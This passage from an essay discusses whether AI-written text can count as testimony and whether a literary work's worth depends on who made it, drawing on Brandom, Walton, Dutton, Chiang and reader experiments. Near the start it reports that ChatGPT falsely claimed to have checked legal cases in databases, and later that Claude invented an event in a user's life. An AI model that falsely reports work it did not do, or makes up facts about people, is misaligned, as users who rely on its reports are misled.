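Magnus makes a related claim, that a chatbot has a model of what people say but not of the world, and so can't be an authority. He gives the example of two lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had received a reply from ChatGPT stating that it had checked the cases in legal databases, which it couldn't do. Many chatbots can now search such sources. A false report of a search would still be a serious fault, but a reader can open the cited case and check it herself.

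Much of this dispute makes no difference to the hotel review, because what matters in a report of experience is whether it comes from someone who was there. A model with all the mental states in dispute would still not have slept in the room. *Fragments* was false testimony even though a person wrote it.

According to the top comment on TsviBT's post, AI text "is not *your* testimony" even if models turn out to have minds. Another reply compares a model to a human ghostwriter, who could also leave a person answerable for words she had barely read. This version of the argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on whether models have minds. But words someone else wrote can still be one's own testimony. Lawyers often draft witness statements, and a witness who reads, corrects and signs one has given her word.

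### What a signature on AI text is worth

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, use the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of assertion to explain why a person's signature matters. For Brandom, asserting something commits the speaker to defend the claim and act accordingly. In one of his examples, a two-year-old announces "The house is on fire" but isn't really making the claim, because the child has no idea that this is a reason to grab a favourite toy and run.

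Sparrow and Flenady argue that nobody can hold a machine morally responsible for what it does. If speakers must answer for what they assert, a machine can't assert anything. They call the result a testimony gap. Unless someone vouches for the machine's output, it is worthless as evidence.

"Worthless" is too strong, as another of Brandom's examples shows. A parrot that reliably squawks "That is red" in front of red things doesn't describe them, but a person who has noticed the pattern can infer that something red is nearby. Sparrow and Flenady accept this, and add that the person is responsible for the inference. They also allow someone to vouch for a system she can't explain, if she has watched it work over time and others have reason to trust her judgment. If the system proves wrong, citing its output may explain her mistake but doesn't justify her claim.

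A person who checks and signs AI text vouches for it, if she knows what she is signing. She can check "I taught in Leeds for six years" from memory, but "Free buses cut traffic by 31%" takes research, and she may not be able to check a claim about a rare disease at all. Sparrow and Flenady worry about this last case, in which others hold her responsible for words she couldn't judge.

*In Defense of Writing With an LLM* (Stafiniak, 2026), a blog essay written with Claude, contains a small example of the problem. Stafiniak publishes philosophy that he develops in conversation with the model, and he credits it openly. The postscript begins with a friend challenging the two of them after reading a draft. Stafiniak then explains in brackets that Claude "jumped to conclusions" and that the friend had never seen the article. Claude had invented an event in Stafiniak's life, and nothing in the prose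 showed this, so only someone who knew the friend could have caught the mistake.

People may not usually read AI drafts that carefully. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, quoted in Daily Nous, sees a large difference between producing a text and "nodding along" while reading one. He thinks it is easy to accept an approximate word once it is on the page. An expert choosing her own words may also respond to things she couldn't list, so she can't check a draft against them. Applicants submitted most of the cover letters from Freelancer.com's one-click tool with little or no editing, which supports the worry about nodding along.

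A note can show how much checking took place, which a signature alone doesn't. One reply to TsviBT's post gives the example of a person who shares a model's summary of a document with a note that she reviewed the summary closely and thinks it is good. The note is plainly her own testimony, and others can hold her to it, even if the summary is no one's testimony.

### Whether an AI can testify

Some philosophers ask whether the model itself could give its word. The usual answer is no, and Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds three assumptions behind it: a testifier must intend to testify, others must be able to judge it as a rational and responsible speaker, and people must be able to trust it and not merely rely on it. The distinction between trust and reliance goes back to the philosopher Annette Baier, who held that trust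 can be betrayed while reliance can only be disappointed.

On Jennifer Lackey's definition, a statement can be testimony because a hearer reasonably takes it to convey information, whatever the speaker intended. She counts Sylvia Plath's diaries, published after her death, as testimony, although Plath had no direct intention that anyone should read them. But Lackey also requires a testifier to be a person, which would exclude a chatbot's answer even when a hearer reasonably takes it to convey information.

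Freiman accepts that machines lack intentions and can't bear responsibility or earn trust in the full sense, and proposes a separate category called AI-testimony. A person gains knowledge this way if an AI generates a statement, no other person is directly involved in producing or delivering it, she perceives it much as she would a human's statement, and it is true. A virtual assistant's own answer about how many vaccine doses people have received counts. A recorded railway announcement doesn't, because the words existed beforehand, and a phone that reads out a brother's text message only passes on the brother's testimony.

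This gives a name to something common, but it doesn't help a reader decide when to believe a chatbot. The condition about resembling a human also has little to do with reliability, since the same vaccine figure is just as trustworthy on a plain chart. Freiman leaves for later how to divide responsibility among the many people behind a system. Weng Hong's *How is "AI testimony" possible?* (2026) responds to Freiman by defending "technological testimony".

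Other accounts treat AI text as something between a witness's testimony and an instrument's reading. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* holds that only a cooperative speaker can make assertions, but that models can pass on knowledge in another way. According to *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), a model trained on text inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". The thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026) argues for modelling AIs as testifiers, since people must choose which AIs to rely on, just as they choose among human experts.

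*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) observes that people already treat AI systems as informants, whose statements they engage with, and not as instruments like thermometers. Yet they dismiss the same systems' statements about inner states. The paper considers the objection that a model's statements about facts really do differ from its statements about its feelings. The bedbug example gives this objection some support. A model can be right about capital cities because its training favoured correct answers, but it might describe feelings equally often whether or not it had any.

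Most of this disagreement is about whether testimony requires someone who can be held responsible for it, which would rule out models, or only the reliable conveying of information, which some models can do. Under either definition, a patient who asks a chatbot about a drug still needs to know how often it is right about drugs and who is responsible if it is wrong. Magnus warns that no single figure can measure a chatbot's reliability, because it depends on the model, the topic, the wording of the question and the latest update.

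### AI as one more editor

Daniel Kodsi, the editor of The Philosophers' Magazine, argues that AI drafting is ordinary help, like the teachers, editors, dictionaries and stock phrases writers have always relied on. He allows that some writing is mainly self-expression but thinks academic writing is not: "What matters is the research, not the researcher." *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs*, a reply by a blogger who coaches academic writers, quotes him at length.

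The blogger disagrees about the purpose of academic publication, arguing that good ideas spread anyway through talks and emails. In the blogger's view, scholars publish so that qualified colleagues can find their mistakes, and those colleagues need to correct the researcher's methods as well as the paper. The blogger also notes that in scandals over research that couldn't be reproduced, authors have often blamed assistants or co-authors for the errors.

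Kodsi is right that outside help doesn't make a text any less its author's. But a model, unlike a dictionary, can add a claim to an article. A human assistant can too, but the assistant can say where the claim came from if a colleague asks. Any kind of help is best judged by whether it put something into the text that the person signing it can't defend. By that standard, a researcher can have a model untangle her sentences but not supply three studies she hasn't read.

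Kodsi's magazine, The Philosophers' Magazine, later published a longer defence, *Against AI Exceptionalism* (2026), whose author note describes ChatGPT 5.4. The essay grants that diaries, letters, memoirs and lyric poems can invite readers to attend to another mind, but holds that people mostly read to understand a subject or enjoy a form. Readers can judge this argument for themselves. But the essay also asserts that critics make certain claims "again and again", and names none of them. To trust that assertion, readers need it to come from someone who has read the critics.

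### Writing as a way of thinking

Another objection to AI drafting is that the person who signs the text may not have done the thinking. The blogger jamescosullivan, in *Writing is thinking*, rejects the common defence that the idea was the writer's and the model only expressed it. He thinks an idea is vaguer and less stable before it is written down than the finished sentence makes it seem. He quotes a line that E. M. Forster made famous: "How can I know what I think till I see what I say?"

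TsviBT reports that writing always brings up new thoughts, and compares having a model write for you to making a video of your AI lookalike exercising. The blogger who answered Kodsi adds that writing paragraphs makes scholars connect their claims, so when one turns out to be false, they can see which others depend on it.

Stafiniak thinks a person can do the thinking behind an article without writing its sentences. He bases his articles on years of reading and several hours of conversation with Claude. He has a full-time job, and he argues that for someone in his position the choice is between an AI-written article and none.

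People can think without writing, for example by arguing with a friend, and Stafiniak's conversations may serve the same purpose. But he says that some of the arguments, examples and citations come from the model, and that he keeps them because they are interesting, even where they aren't exactly what he would have written. He likens his role to a curator's. So the objection applies to some extent to his own practice, though it wouldn't apply to someone who worked out every claim in conversation and then had a model write them up.

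He recognises the drawback for readers, who normally use an author's phrasing to judge how firmly the author holds a view. He proposes distinguishing the claims he would defend under pressure from those he is only trying out, so that readers could hold him to the former and treat the latter as suggestions.

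## Whether a literary work's worth depends on how it was made

A reader of poems seldom has to take the poet's word for a fact, so the case against AI testimony doesn't settle how good an AI poem can be. The argument from identical texts would settle it if a poem's quality depended only on its words, but critics and philosophers of art were disputing that premise long before language models existed. An invented poem helps to compare their views:

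> I still buy the bread you like.  
> On Thursdays it goes in the bin.  
> The men who come must think  
> we are people who waste bread.

Suppose a woman wrote these lines a few months after her husband died. Now suppose instead that a model produced them when a user typed "write a short poem about grief".

### Judging only the words

Wimsatt and Beardsley (1946), in *The Intentional Fallacy*, argued that an author's intention is "neither available nor desirable" as a standard for judging a work's success. If a poet did what she meant to do, the poem shows it, and if she failed, a critic has to look elsewhere, perhaps in her letters, for a purpose that never got into the poem. They compare judging a poem to judging a pudding, where the test is whether it works.

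One of Wimsatt and Beardsley's examples is T. S. Eliot's "Prufrock", whose speaker has heard mermaids singing. John Donne also wrote a line about hearing mermaids. Eliot was alive when their essay came out in 1946, so a critic could have written to ask whether he had Donne in mind. Wimsatt and Beardsley say his answer would have had nothing to do with the poem, and that a critic should ask whether the allusion makes sense there.

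By this standard the two bread poems are equally good. Even a short lyric has a speaker, and Wimsatt and Beardsley want readers to attribute its feelings to that speaker and to treat any claim about the author's own feelings as a guess about her life. Whoever wrote the lines, the speaker says "you like" and "we" as if her husband were still alive. Only the biography has changed, and Wimsatt and Beardsley treat biography as a respectable but separate subject.

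Wimsatt and Beardsley accept that origins sometimes matter. They agree that a poem's words come "out of a head, not out of a hat", but deny that the poet's design is the measure of the poem's worth. They also admit some evidence about what a word meant to an author and her circle. If "the bread you like" had been a private joke in the widow's family, the joke might be part of her poem's meaning, and the model's poem would have no such history. They exempt practical messages, which succeed only if the reader works out what the sender intended. A condolence letter is surely closer to a practical message than to a poem.

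Barthes (1967), in *The Death of the Author*, objects instead to critics who explain Baudelaire's poems by his failures as a man, because he thinks such explanations close off further interpretation. He quotes a sentence about womanhood from a story by Balzac and asks whether the speaker is the story's hero, Balzac the man, Balzac the literary author, or common wisdom. He thinks nobody can know. He describes a text as "a tissue of quotations" from the surrounding culture that come together in the reader.

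Barthes's description fits a language model closely, but he is writing about what texts mean and who may decide it. He doesn't rank texts, and nothing in the essay implies that two poems with the same words are equally good. He even remarks that where a shaman or reciter tells a people's stories, listeners may admire the performance. A reader told about the widow might say "so that's what it means" and stop thinking about the poem. Barthes would object to that, and presumably as much to a reader who stopped thinking about the poem because a model wrote it.

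In *On the death of the author and the birth of the detector*, a blog essay written with AI help, Welty draws on both works to argue that an author's identity is irrelevant to interpretation and that readers should judge the work itself. He makes exceptions for credit, legal responsibility and memoir. To draw a conclusion about worth from this claim about interpretation, one must also assume that a work is worth whatever a reader can get out of interpreting it, which the philosophers discussed next deny.

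### What kind of thing the reader takes it for

In "Categories of Art" (1970), the American philosopher Kendall Walton argued that what people see in a work depends on the kind of work they take it to be. Viewers ignore features that are standard for that kind, such as flatness in a painting. They find expression in features that vary from one example to the next, such as the colours.

Walton imagined a society that has no paintings but makes "guernicas", reliefs with the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* and surfaces that bulge in different ways. People there would take the colours and shapes for granted and notice that Picasso's version was flat. It seems violent and vital to us, but Walton writes that it would probably seem "cold, stark, lifeless", or perhaps restful, to them (reprinted in Futility Closet, *Modes of Expression*, 2020).

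The bread poem could change in the same way. Among poems by mourners, many of which mention stars and angels, its bareness looks like restraint. To a reader who has seen fifty AI poems about grief, all with a household object and a flat last line, the bareness may seem ordinary. If the AI label makes her read the poem as one of those fifty, it really does strike her differently, and she isn't pretending to like it less.

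Walton held that some ways of seeing a work are more correct than others. Savčić (2025), in *Artworks or Aesthetic Objects*, sets out Walton's four tests for the correct category in which to see a work. The work should have many of the category's standard features and be better when seen that way. The artist should have intended it for that category, and the artist's society should have recognised the category. Without the last two tests, a critic could make any bad work seem good by inventing a category that suited it. Half a century later, in *Aesthetic Properties*, Walton still treats what we see in art as both perceptual and dependent on context.

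Savčić applies the tests to AICAN, an image-making system trained on more than 80,000 artworks and rewarded for departing from established styles. AICAN has no intentions, and society has no established category for its novel images, so Savčić concludes that there is no correct way to see them. People can enjoy them as they enjoy clouds or mountains, and a viewer who finds one gloomy is not wrong. Savčić therefore calls them aesthetic objects rather than artworks.

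This argument is weaker for the bread poem. A language model mostly imitates established forms, and the poem of mourning is one of the oldest. The user also intended the poem to be about grief. Savčić thinks judging a work correctly requires narrower categories, since a Mondrian looks different to someone who knows his other paintings, but a user can ask for a narrow style too.

Walton's own theory may also allow less difference between the two poems than it first seems to. He admits only categories whose members people can recognise by perceiving them. This rule excludes "etchings", because that category depends on how the artist made the print, but allows "prints that look like etchings". It would likewise exclude "poems by bereaved people" but allow "poems that read as if a bereaved person wrote them", which includes the model's poem as much as the widow's.

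The philosopher Nick Zangwill, whose objection Savčić discusses, doubts that categories matter so much. He thinks people who call a flat guernica lifeless may only mean that it is less lively than most guernicas. Similarly, someone who calls the bread poem "good for a machine" may be comparing it with other machine poems, without saying that it would be better or worse if a person had written it.

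### Forgery and achievement

Philosophers have mostly used forgery to debate whether identical works can differ in worth. In the 1930s the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren, whom critics had dismissed, began to forge Vermeers. One leading expert called *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus* Vermeer's masterpiece. After the war, the Dutch authorities arrested van Meegeren for selling a national treasure, another supposed Vermeer, to Hermann Göring, and he confessed that he had forged both paintings. *Emmaus* looked the same as before, but its admirers had to decide whether they had been wrong to admire it.

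In "What Is Wrong with a Forgery?" (1965), Alfred Lessing argued that a forgery has no aesthetic fault. He thought it could be as beautiful as an original, and that people who stop finding it beautiful when they learn the truth are confused or snobbish. The fault he saw was a lack of originality. Vermeer found a new way to paint in the seventeenth century, and the forger van Meegeren repeated it in the twentieth. In a passage quoted by PopMatters, Lessing says a forgery offends against "the spirit of art" rather than against beauty or morality.

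Lessing would have to call the two bread poems equally beautiful. He would also have trouble calling one more original than the other, since plain poems about a dead person's belongings were already common when the widow and the model wrote theirs.

In *Artistic Crimes*, Dutton rejects Lessing's division between a work's beauty and its other qualities. He imagines a listener, Smith, who is thrilled by the speed and control of a new recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Etudes*. His friend Jones then tells him that the pianist played at practice tempo and the engineers sped up the tape. Smith loses his enthusiasm, and Dutton thinks this is reasonable, because Smith was admiring what he thought a person had done with ten fingers, not fast sounds as such.

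Dutton sees every artwork as the result of a performance, in which someone solves problems with limited means. Someone who finds a curious object and takes it for a carving may call it witty or economical. If it turns out to be a natural object, she can still enjoy its shape, but those words no longer apply. He considers a forgery a misrepresented achievement, along with an "improvisation" that the musician secretly wrote beforehand. By contrast, little changes if scholars find that Shelley wrote a few decent stanzas credited to Keats, because the achievement is much the same.

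On this account, a reader who believes the widow wrote the bread poem admires her for conveying a death without mentioning it. If a model wrote it, the reader has misunderstood what she was admiring. That doesn't make the poem worthless. Dutton says Smith may come to admire the engineers instead, and he calls it philistine to throw out a work merely because someone forged it. He also calls people philistine if they think only the surface counts.

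What the reader should admire in the model's case is less clear. Philosophy of the Arts (2008), a university blog, applied Dutton's idea to machine art and found no achievement in a machine's output. Commenting on Dutton's paper in 1977, Walton suggested another difficulty. A believer may see God's hand in the Grand Canyon, he said, but making it would hardly be an achievement for someone all-powerful, because it would be "too easy to be impressive". The same difficulty may apply to a model, which can write a hundred poems about grief with little effort.

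Irvin (2007) argues in *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding* that undetected forgeries do an aesthetic harm that Lessing's answer leaves out. They mislead people about which qualities go together and how works are related historically. Dutton thinks van Meegeren's fake Vermeers looked less and less like Vermeer's work over time, but that experts accepted the later ones partly because they resembled the earlier fakes. Similarly, if models had secretly written half the poems in an anthology by bereaved people, its readers would get a false idea of how people write about grief, even if they enjoyed every poem. Honest labels would prevent this harm, whatever their effect on readers' ratings.

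### Objections to the achievement view

In *An Ontology of Art* (1989), the philosopher Gregory Currie went further than Dutton and identified a work with the act of making it. One of his arguments concerned a Martian child who paints a picture that looks exactly like *Guernica*. Martians are such good artists that nobody on Mars finds it remarkable. Currie thought Picasso's painting was better, because it rose further above what people around him could do.

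If he was right, a model's poem may be unremarkable because any current model can write one like it, while the widow's is still an achievement by human standards. People still admire chess players for the same reason, although computers have long played better.

Currie (2021), in *The agency in art*, gives up the claim that a work is the act of making it. He now thinks the *Mona Lisa* could have been painted by someone else, or even have come from a paint spill, and still have been the same picture. But he thinks the spilled version might deserve no appreciation, since appreciating a work requires some understanding of how its artist made it. This view fits the bread poem because it allows the same poem to deserve different responses depending on whether the widow or the model wrote it.

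Grant (2019), in *Art and achievement*, raises several problems for the view that achievement explains a work's worth. One is that many things that make an achievement greater do not make the work better. James Boswell finished his life of Samuel Johnson after losing his wife, while drinking heavily and failing in his career. These hardships made writing the book a more impressive feat, but they do not make it better literature. The widow's grief presumably made her poem harder to write too, and by the same reasoning this difficulty does not make the poem better.

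Another problem is luck. Grant imagines an actor with no sense of timing who always counts to two before speaking. One night two seconds happens to be the perfect pause, and the line is hilarious. Her delivery was good, but it was not an achievement. A poem could likewise have merit even if nobody achieved anything in producing it.

Better tools are also a problem for the view that a work's worth depends on how it was made. A violinist who plays a Stradivarius may sound better than an equally skilled one with a poorer instrument. Her performance is better because it is more beautiful, and Grant sees no need to call it a greater achievement as well. Similarly, a poet who gets a better line by asking a model has a better poem in this respect.

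Grant proposes that skill, imagination and perceptiveness make a work better when the work shows them, even if the attempt fails. A detective story in which the dog turns out to be the murderer may not work, but it shows more invention than one in which the butler did it. This could explain why a critic prefers a flawed, ambitious story to a smooth one written by a model. Her preference would then be a judgment about the stories, not a prejudice about their authors.

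Under Grant's proposal, much of the bread poem's worth depends on who wrote the line about the men who collect the rubbish. If the widow wrote it, she noticed that strangers could misread her grief as waste, and the poem shows how perceptive she was. Grant also discusses a machine that sprays paint at random and happens to reproduce a famous painting by Giorgione. Its picture shows no skill because nobody exercised any. A language model falls somewhere between the widow and the machine, because its lines are far from random and draw on what millions of people noticed and wrote down. Whether the poem shows the model's own perceptiveness depends on whether anything the model does counts as perceiving. People who readily call a chess program skilful may still hesitate to call a model perceptive about grief.

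Grant accepts that some of a work's merit has nothing to do with excellence, so a poem that showed no excellence could still be good. Someone who ties a work's worth to achievement can likewise accept that some merit has nothing to do with achievement. Or they can define an achievement as making something that comparable artists would have found especially hard to make, though it is difficult to say which artists are comparable to a language model.

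### Identical words and accidental poems

Jorge Luis Borges's story "Pierre Menard, Author of the *Quixote*" (1939) is the standard example of two literary works with the same words. Menard, an invented French writer of the early twentieth century, sets out to write parts of *Don Quixote* without copying them, and manages two chapters and a fragment. The narrator compares the two writers' identical versions of a passage that calls history the mother of truth. He reads Cervantes's version as ordinary rhetorical praise of history, but finds in Menard's, written by a contemporary of the philosopher William James, a startling claim that history creates truth. He also finds Menard's Spanish archaic and affected, whereas Cervantes wrote in the Spanish of his day.

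Borges was partly making fun of critics, and the philosophers Nelson Goodman and Catherine Elgin replied that Menard had only produced another copy of Cervantes's text. Currie notes that the matter is hard to settle for literature because a novel, unlike a painting, isn't a particular object. Two paintings that look alike are still two objects, but some philosophers use context to distinguish novels with the same words.

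The example supports less than people sometimes think. The narrator's contrasts depend mostly on how the language and its ideas changed in the three centuries between the authors. Even Wimsatt and Beardsley could accept such a contrast, since they say that "the meaning of words is the history of words". The two bread poems have the same date and the same public language, so any difference between them has to come from the authors alone.

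The Ern Malley hoax is a closer precedent for AI writing. In 1943 two Australian poets, James McAuley and Harold Stewart, decided to show that admirers of modernist verse couldn't tell it from nonsense. They put together the poems in an afternoon, taking phrases from whatever books were at hand, including a dictionary of quotations and a report on draining mosquito swamps. They attributed the poems to Ern Malley, a dead mechanic they had invented, and sent them in the name of his invented sister to Max Harris, the editor of the magazine *Angry Penguins*. Harris published them enthusiastically in 1944, and the hoax soon came out. But some readers went on admiring the poems. The English critic Herbert Read defended them, and the American poets John Ashbery and Kenneth Koch later championed them.

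Wimsatt and Beardsley would not object to these admirers, because they don't accept an author's intention as a standard for judging a work, whether the author meant to write rubbish or a masterpiece. Walton's approach raises the question of whether to read the poems as modernist verse or as parody. Grant quotes a similar case from the philosopher Alex Neill, about a poem that seems dreadfully sentimental until the reader learns that it was an exercise in sentimentality. What seemed heavy-handed then seems deft. Clumsy lines in Malley may likewise become good jokes when read as parody, though Ashbery presumably wasn't admiring them as jokes.

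Dutton thinks Harris misjudged the achievement, which was an excellent parody. A reader could also argue that McAuley and Stewart were real poets whose skill showed despite their efforts to suppress it, since they picked the phrases and kept the ones that sounded right. If that explains why the poems are good, the Malley case gives little support to the idea that good poems can exist without an author. But it does show that serious readers can admire a poem whose makers meant nothing by it, and that they may still admire it after learning the truth.

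### Originals, copies and effort

The psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom ran five experiments, reported in *Art and Authenticity*, in which people considered imaginary cases of someone duplicating an object such as a painting or a piece of furniture. People valued an original artwork above a perfect duplicate. Newman and Bloom explain this by arguing that people judge an artwork as a performance, a unique creative act, and also value an object that the artist has touched.

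The idea of performance carries over easily to literature, but the idea of the artist's touch doesn't, since no poet has touched the copy of a poem on a website. The experiments also compared originals with duplicates, and an AI story isn't usually a duplicate of anything. Currie takes the results as a sign that a work's history matters in ordinary opinion, as it does in his own theory. He dismisses the artist's touch as irrelevant to serious criticism. Popular opinion can't prove a theory of value, but it is evidence against the suggestion that philosophers invented the importance of origins.

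The case for effort as a source of worth is weaker. Kruger and colleagues (2004) found that people rated a poem, a painting and a suit of armour more highly when they believed each had taken longer to make. The effect was stronger when quality was hard to judge. This suggests that people use effort as a proxy for quality, and that proxy should matter less to someone who has read a poem closely. Currie reports that the effect disappeared among people who had first encountered the idea that good art takes talent.

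Currie doubts that hours of labour are a merit in themselves. The poet A. E. Housman said that lines and whole stanzas came to him on afternoon walks after a pint of beer, and readers have no reason to value those stanzas less for it. So if readers enjoy an AI story less only because they assume it took six minutes to write, they can't justify that by appealing to achievement unless the short time means that nobody exercised any skill or imagination.

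### Ted Chiang on choices

In a 2024 *New Yorker* essay, "Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art", the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argues that art results from making many choices. A writer chooses almost every word, so a 10,000-word story takes something like 10,000 choices. Someone who types a 100-word prompt makes about 100, and the program has to fill in the rest. It can average other writers' choices, which gives bland results, or imitate one writer's style, which gives derivative ones.

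Chiang doesn't rule out art made with AI. He discusses the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images with DALL-E, repeatedly revising his instructions, to get 20 for an exhibition. Chiang objects to the promise that a program can supply the result without the user having to make the choices.

One reply is that a person can make choices by selecting among a model's drafts, but selection adds fewer choices than it seems to. Picking the best of 1,000 drafts narrows the result only as much as about ten yes-or-no decisions, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A writer with just two options for each of 10,000 words would make 10,000 such decisions. So someone who wants to shape a story has to change her instructions or its sentences, as Miller did with his images, rather than wait for a better draft.

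Another reply is that a few choices can matter more than thousands. A photographer may make only a handful before pressing the shutter. The artist Sol LeWitt wrote in 1967 that in conceptual art the idea "becomes the machine that makes the art" and carrying it out is a formality. Philosophy of the Arts quotes him and asks whether this is why people doubt that conceptual art is art. In the bread poem, the choice to bring in the rubbish collectors matters more than all the other choices combined. If the user had put it in her prompt, a large part of the poem's merit would be hers.

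Chiang's prediction about quality has held up only partly. The fine-tuned models in the contest by Chakrabarty and colleagues were designed to be derivative, and expert readers still preferred their passages to those by trained writers. Other researchers found that AI stories tend to be alike, which fits his prediction better. But a model's success in blind comparisons doesn't refute his claim that art consists of choices, because readers in those tests judge the words without knowing how many choices anyone made.

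### Which ratings a label should change

If achievement is part of a work's worth, a reader who marks a text down on learning that a model wrote it may be partly right. How far she should mark it down depends on how much of its worth comes from achievement. Suppose that the magazine's reader gave her story six points for how well it worked on the page and two for the imagination she credited to its author. When she learns that a model wrote it, she can reasonably take back up to two points, but she took back three. Wimsatt and Beardsley would have her keep the score at eight, while someone who thought that all artistic merit was achievement might have her lower it to zero.

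Ratings dropped by about 6% on average in the experiments by Raj and colleagues. Anyone who thinks achievement makes up at least a sixteenth of a poem's worth could defend a drop of that size, provided the participants were rating the poem's worth as art.

Often they were rating something else. The achievement behind a text doesn't affect how clear or accurate it is, and it should affect reported enjoyment only if the label changes the experience, as Walton's theory allows. Achievement is more relevant to questions about skill, imagination, originality or artistic merit.

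Haverals and Martin asked people which of two passages better matched a named style, such as Cockney. Currie thinks somebody must have made a thing for it to have a style, but that its particular style depends partly on how it seems to have been made. A label naming a passage's source doesn't make it sound more like Cockney. So the 13.7-point shift Haverals and Martin measured is hard to justify by the writer's achievement, and "bias" seems the right word for it.

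There is also reason to doubt that readers in these experiments were responding to achievement. Raj and colleagues found that the AI label lowered ratings of artistry and of objective quality by about the same amount. Readers who cared about achievement should have lowered the artistry ratings more than the quality ratings. Perhaps the readers didn't notice the difference between the questions, or perhaps the label made them think less of the text in every respect.

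A reader can test her consistency on cases that involve no machine. Auguste Maquet, Alexandre Dumas's collaborator, drafted plots and outlines for *The Three Musketeers*, and Welty describes an 1845 pamphlet that accused Dumas of running a novel factory. If achievement counts toward a work's worth, a reader who thought Dumas did everything should credit part of the plot to Maquet, but she has no reason to think less of the novel, since it still took skill to make, even if two people shared the work. She should treat a writer who used a model the same way, by asking what the writer contributed.

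The label "AI" seldom shows how much a person contributed to a poem. It covers a user who typed six words and published the resulting poem about bread without reading it. It also covers a widow who rejected thirty of a model's attempts, added the rubbish collectors to the poem herself and changed "liked" to "like". Someone who marks both poems down by the same amount can't be measuring achievement.

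## Preferring human authors, and rules that require them

A reader may think a model's poem about grief is as good as a widow's and still prefer to read the widow's. This preference for human authors is separate from using the source as a clue to quality and from deciding how much credit each author deserves. Blind comparisons can't refute it, because it isn't a claim about the text. Whether it is reasonable depends on why the reader has it.

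### Reasons that are not about the prose

Some readers want contact with a person. When the EA Forum's moderators (2026) asked for comments on their rule about AI writing, one reader replied that the quality of ideas was only half of what mattered, and the other half was the discussion itself, "the mingling of our minds". This reader didn't mind if a model had done most of the research and planning for a post, as long as a person had written the words.

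Preferring human authors is a taste, like preferring a concert to an equally good recording, and nobody has to defend it with evidence about the quality of the writing. Claiming a right to know whether a person wrote a text needs more support, because a right puts a duty on other people. The claim is plausible on a forum people join for conversation, but much weaker for the instructions that come with a kettle.

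Wanting writers to earn a living is a moral reason to prefer human authors, and it doesn't require believing that they write better novels. Someone can likewise buy fair-trade coffee so that growers earn more without claiming that it tastes better. This applies mostly to purchases, so it gives readers little reason to skip a free AI-assisted post by a hobbyist nobody was going to pay. It may even favour a novelist who supports herself by finishing books faster with a model's help.

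Other readers object to how companies trained the models. Dancey-Downs writes that the word "ethical" rings hollow while AI companies train on "stolen work". She describes a protest book, *Don't Steal This Book*, with 88 pages of authors' names followed by 86 blank pages. The blank pages represent what its makers think will be left if Britain legalises such training. This objection is moral too, but it wouldn't apply to a model trained only on books whose authors had agreed. It does apply to the model that corrects a reader's emails, which was trained on the same books, so she is being inconsistent if she rejects AI novels on this ground but keeps using the model for her emails.

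Readers also don't want to be deceived about who wrote a text. The wrong in that case is the false claim of authorship, and an honest label removes it. Leaving out the label can also deceive readers, but only where they are entitled to assume that a person wrote the text, as they may be with a memoir but not with a hotel's list of local restaurants.

None of these reasons is a bias in itself. A reader who says "I'd rather not buy this, because no writer was paid" has given her real reason. But if she writes in a review that the dialogue is wooden, when she would have praised the same dialogue under a person's name, her preference has led her to misdescribe the prose. A judge has less freedom than a private reader. If a contest admits AI work and its organizers promise to reward the best story, a juror who marks AI stories down to protect writers' incomes breaks that promise, however good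 her motive. If the contest is for human writers only, excluding an AI story involves no judgement of its quality.

### What readers say and what they pay

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested whether people would pay for human authorship as well as say they prefer it. In December 2024 they recruited 654 Americans, who all read a short biography of Jason Brown, an acclaimed author, and then the first half of a story GPT-4 had written in his style, about a professor troubled by the rise of AI. The researchers let half the participants believe that Brown had written the story and told the other half that ChatGPT had.

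The story broke off as the professor began to answer a student's email. Participants stated the most they would give up from a 50-cent bonus to read the ending, and the most minutes, up to six, they would spend copying out text for it. The researchers then drew an amount at random. Anyone who had offered at least that much gave up the amount drawn, rather than the amount offered, and read the ending. Participants gained nothing by understating, because their offer determined only whether they got the ending, not how much they gave up for it.

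Participants also rated the story on seven points, such as whether the writing was predictable and whether the narrator sounded authentic. The AI label lowered the combined rating by 0.28 standard deviations, but it had no statistically significant effect on people's offers of money and time or on how long they spent reading. The average offers under the two labels differed by 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes, and people spent about 2% less time reading the story labelled as AI. Abel and Johnson conclude that a professed bias against AI may be a poor guide to what people will pay for.

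The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Participants whose ratings were one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more. If the label had lowered offers in proportion to ratings, the drop would have been about 1.3 cents (0.28 × 4.8). Judging by the reported significance level, the margin of error on the difference in offers was about two cents either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a drop that small. The experiment does show that the label had no large effect on payment.

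The design also gave participants no way to act on some of their reasons for preferring human writing. Afterwards, 36.6% said they would have paid more for a human story than for an AI one, and 1.5% said the opposite. Of those who valued human writing more, 81% said it was more meaningful, 64% cared about writers' livelihoods and 33% had ethical or environmental concerns about AI. But the payments came out of participants' own bonuses and none of the money went to Brown, so someone who wanted to support writers had no reason to offer more when they saw his name. People will also pay a few cents to find out how a story ends even if they don't think the story is very good.

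The participants who said they valued human writing more were also the harshest raters. Under the AI label, their ratings were half a standard deviation lower, and they differed most from the other participants on predictability and authenticity. The story was equally predictable under either label, so some of them probably reported a preference as a fault, as the imaginary reviewer did with the dialogue. But the question about preferences came last, so people who had just marked down a story labeled as AI may have said they preferred human writing to be consistent. Participants who saw the AI label were also 6.6 percentage points less likely to remember who had spoken a certain line, so they may have read the story differently.

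In *Would you read a story written by a machine?*, a short article about the experiment, Abel and Johnson (2025) write that many people seem unwilling to back their beliefs with money. What people pay in private for half a story helps a publisher predict sales, but what they say they value is better evidence of which rules they would choose for a prize or a forum, where they decide for everyone. Similarly, people who order their books online may still support a planning rule that protects their town's small shops because they value them.

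The experiment also began after people had agreed to read, so, as Abel and Johnson point out, it can't show how many would decline to start a story labelled as AI-generated.

### Cheap text and two forum rules

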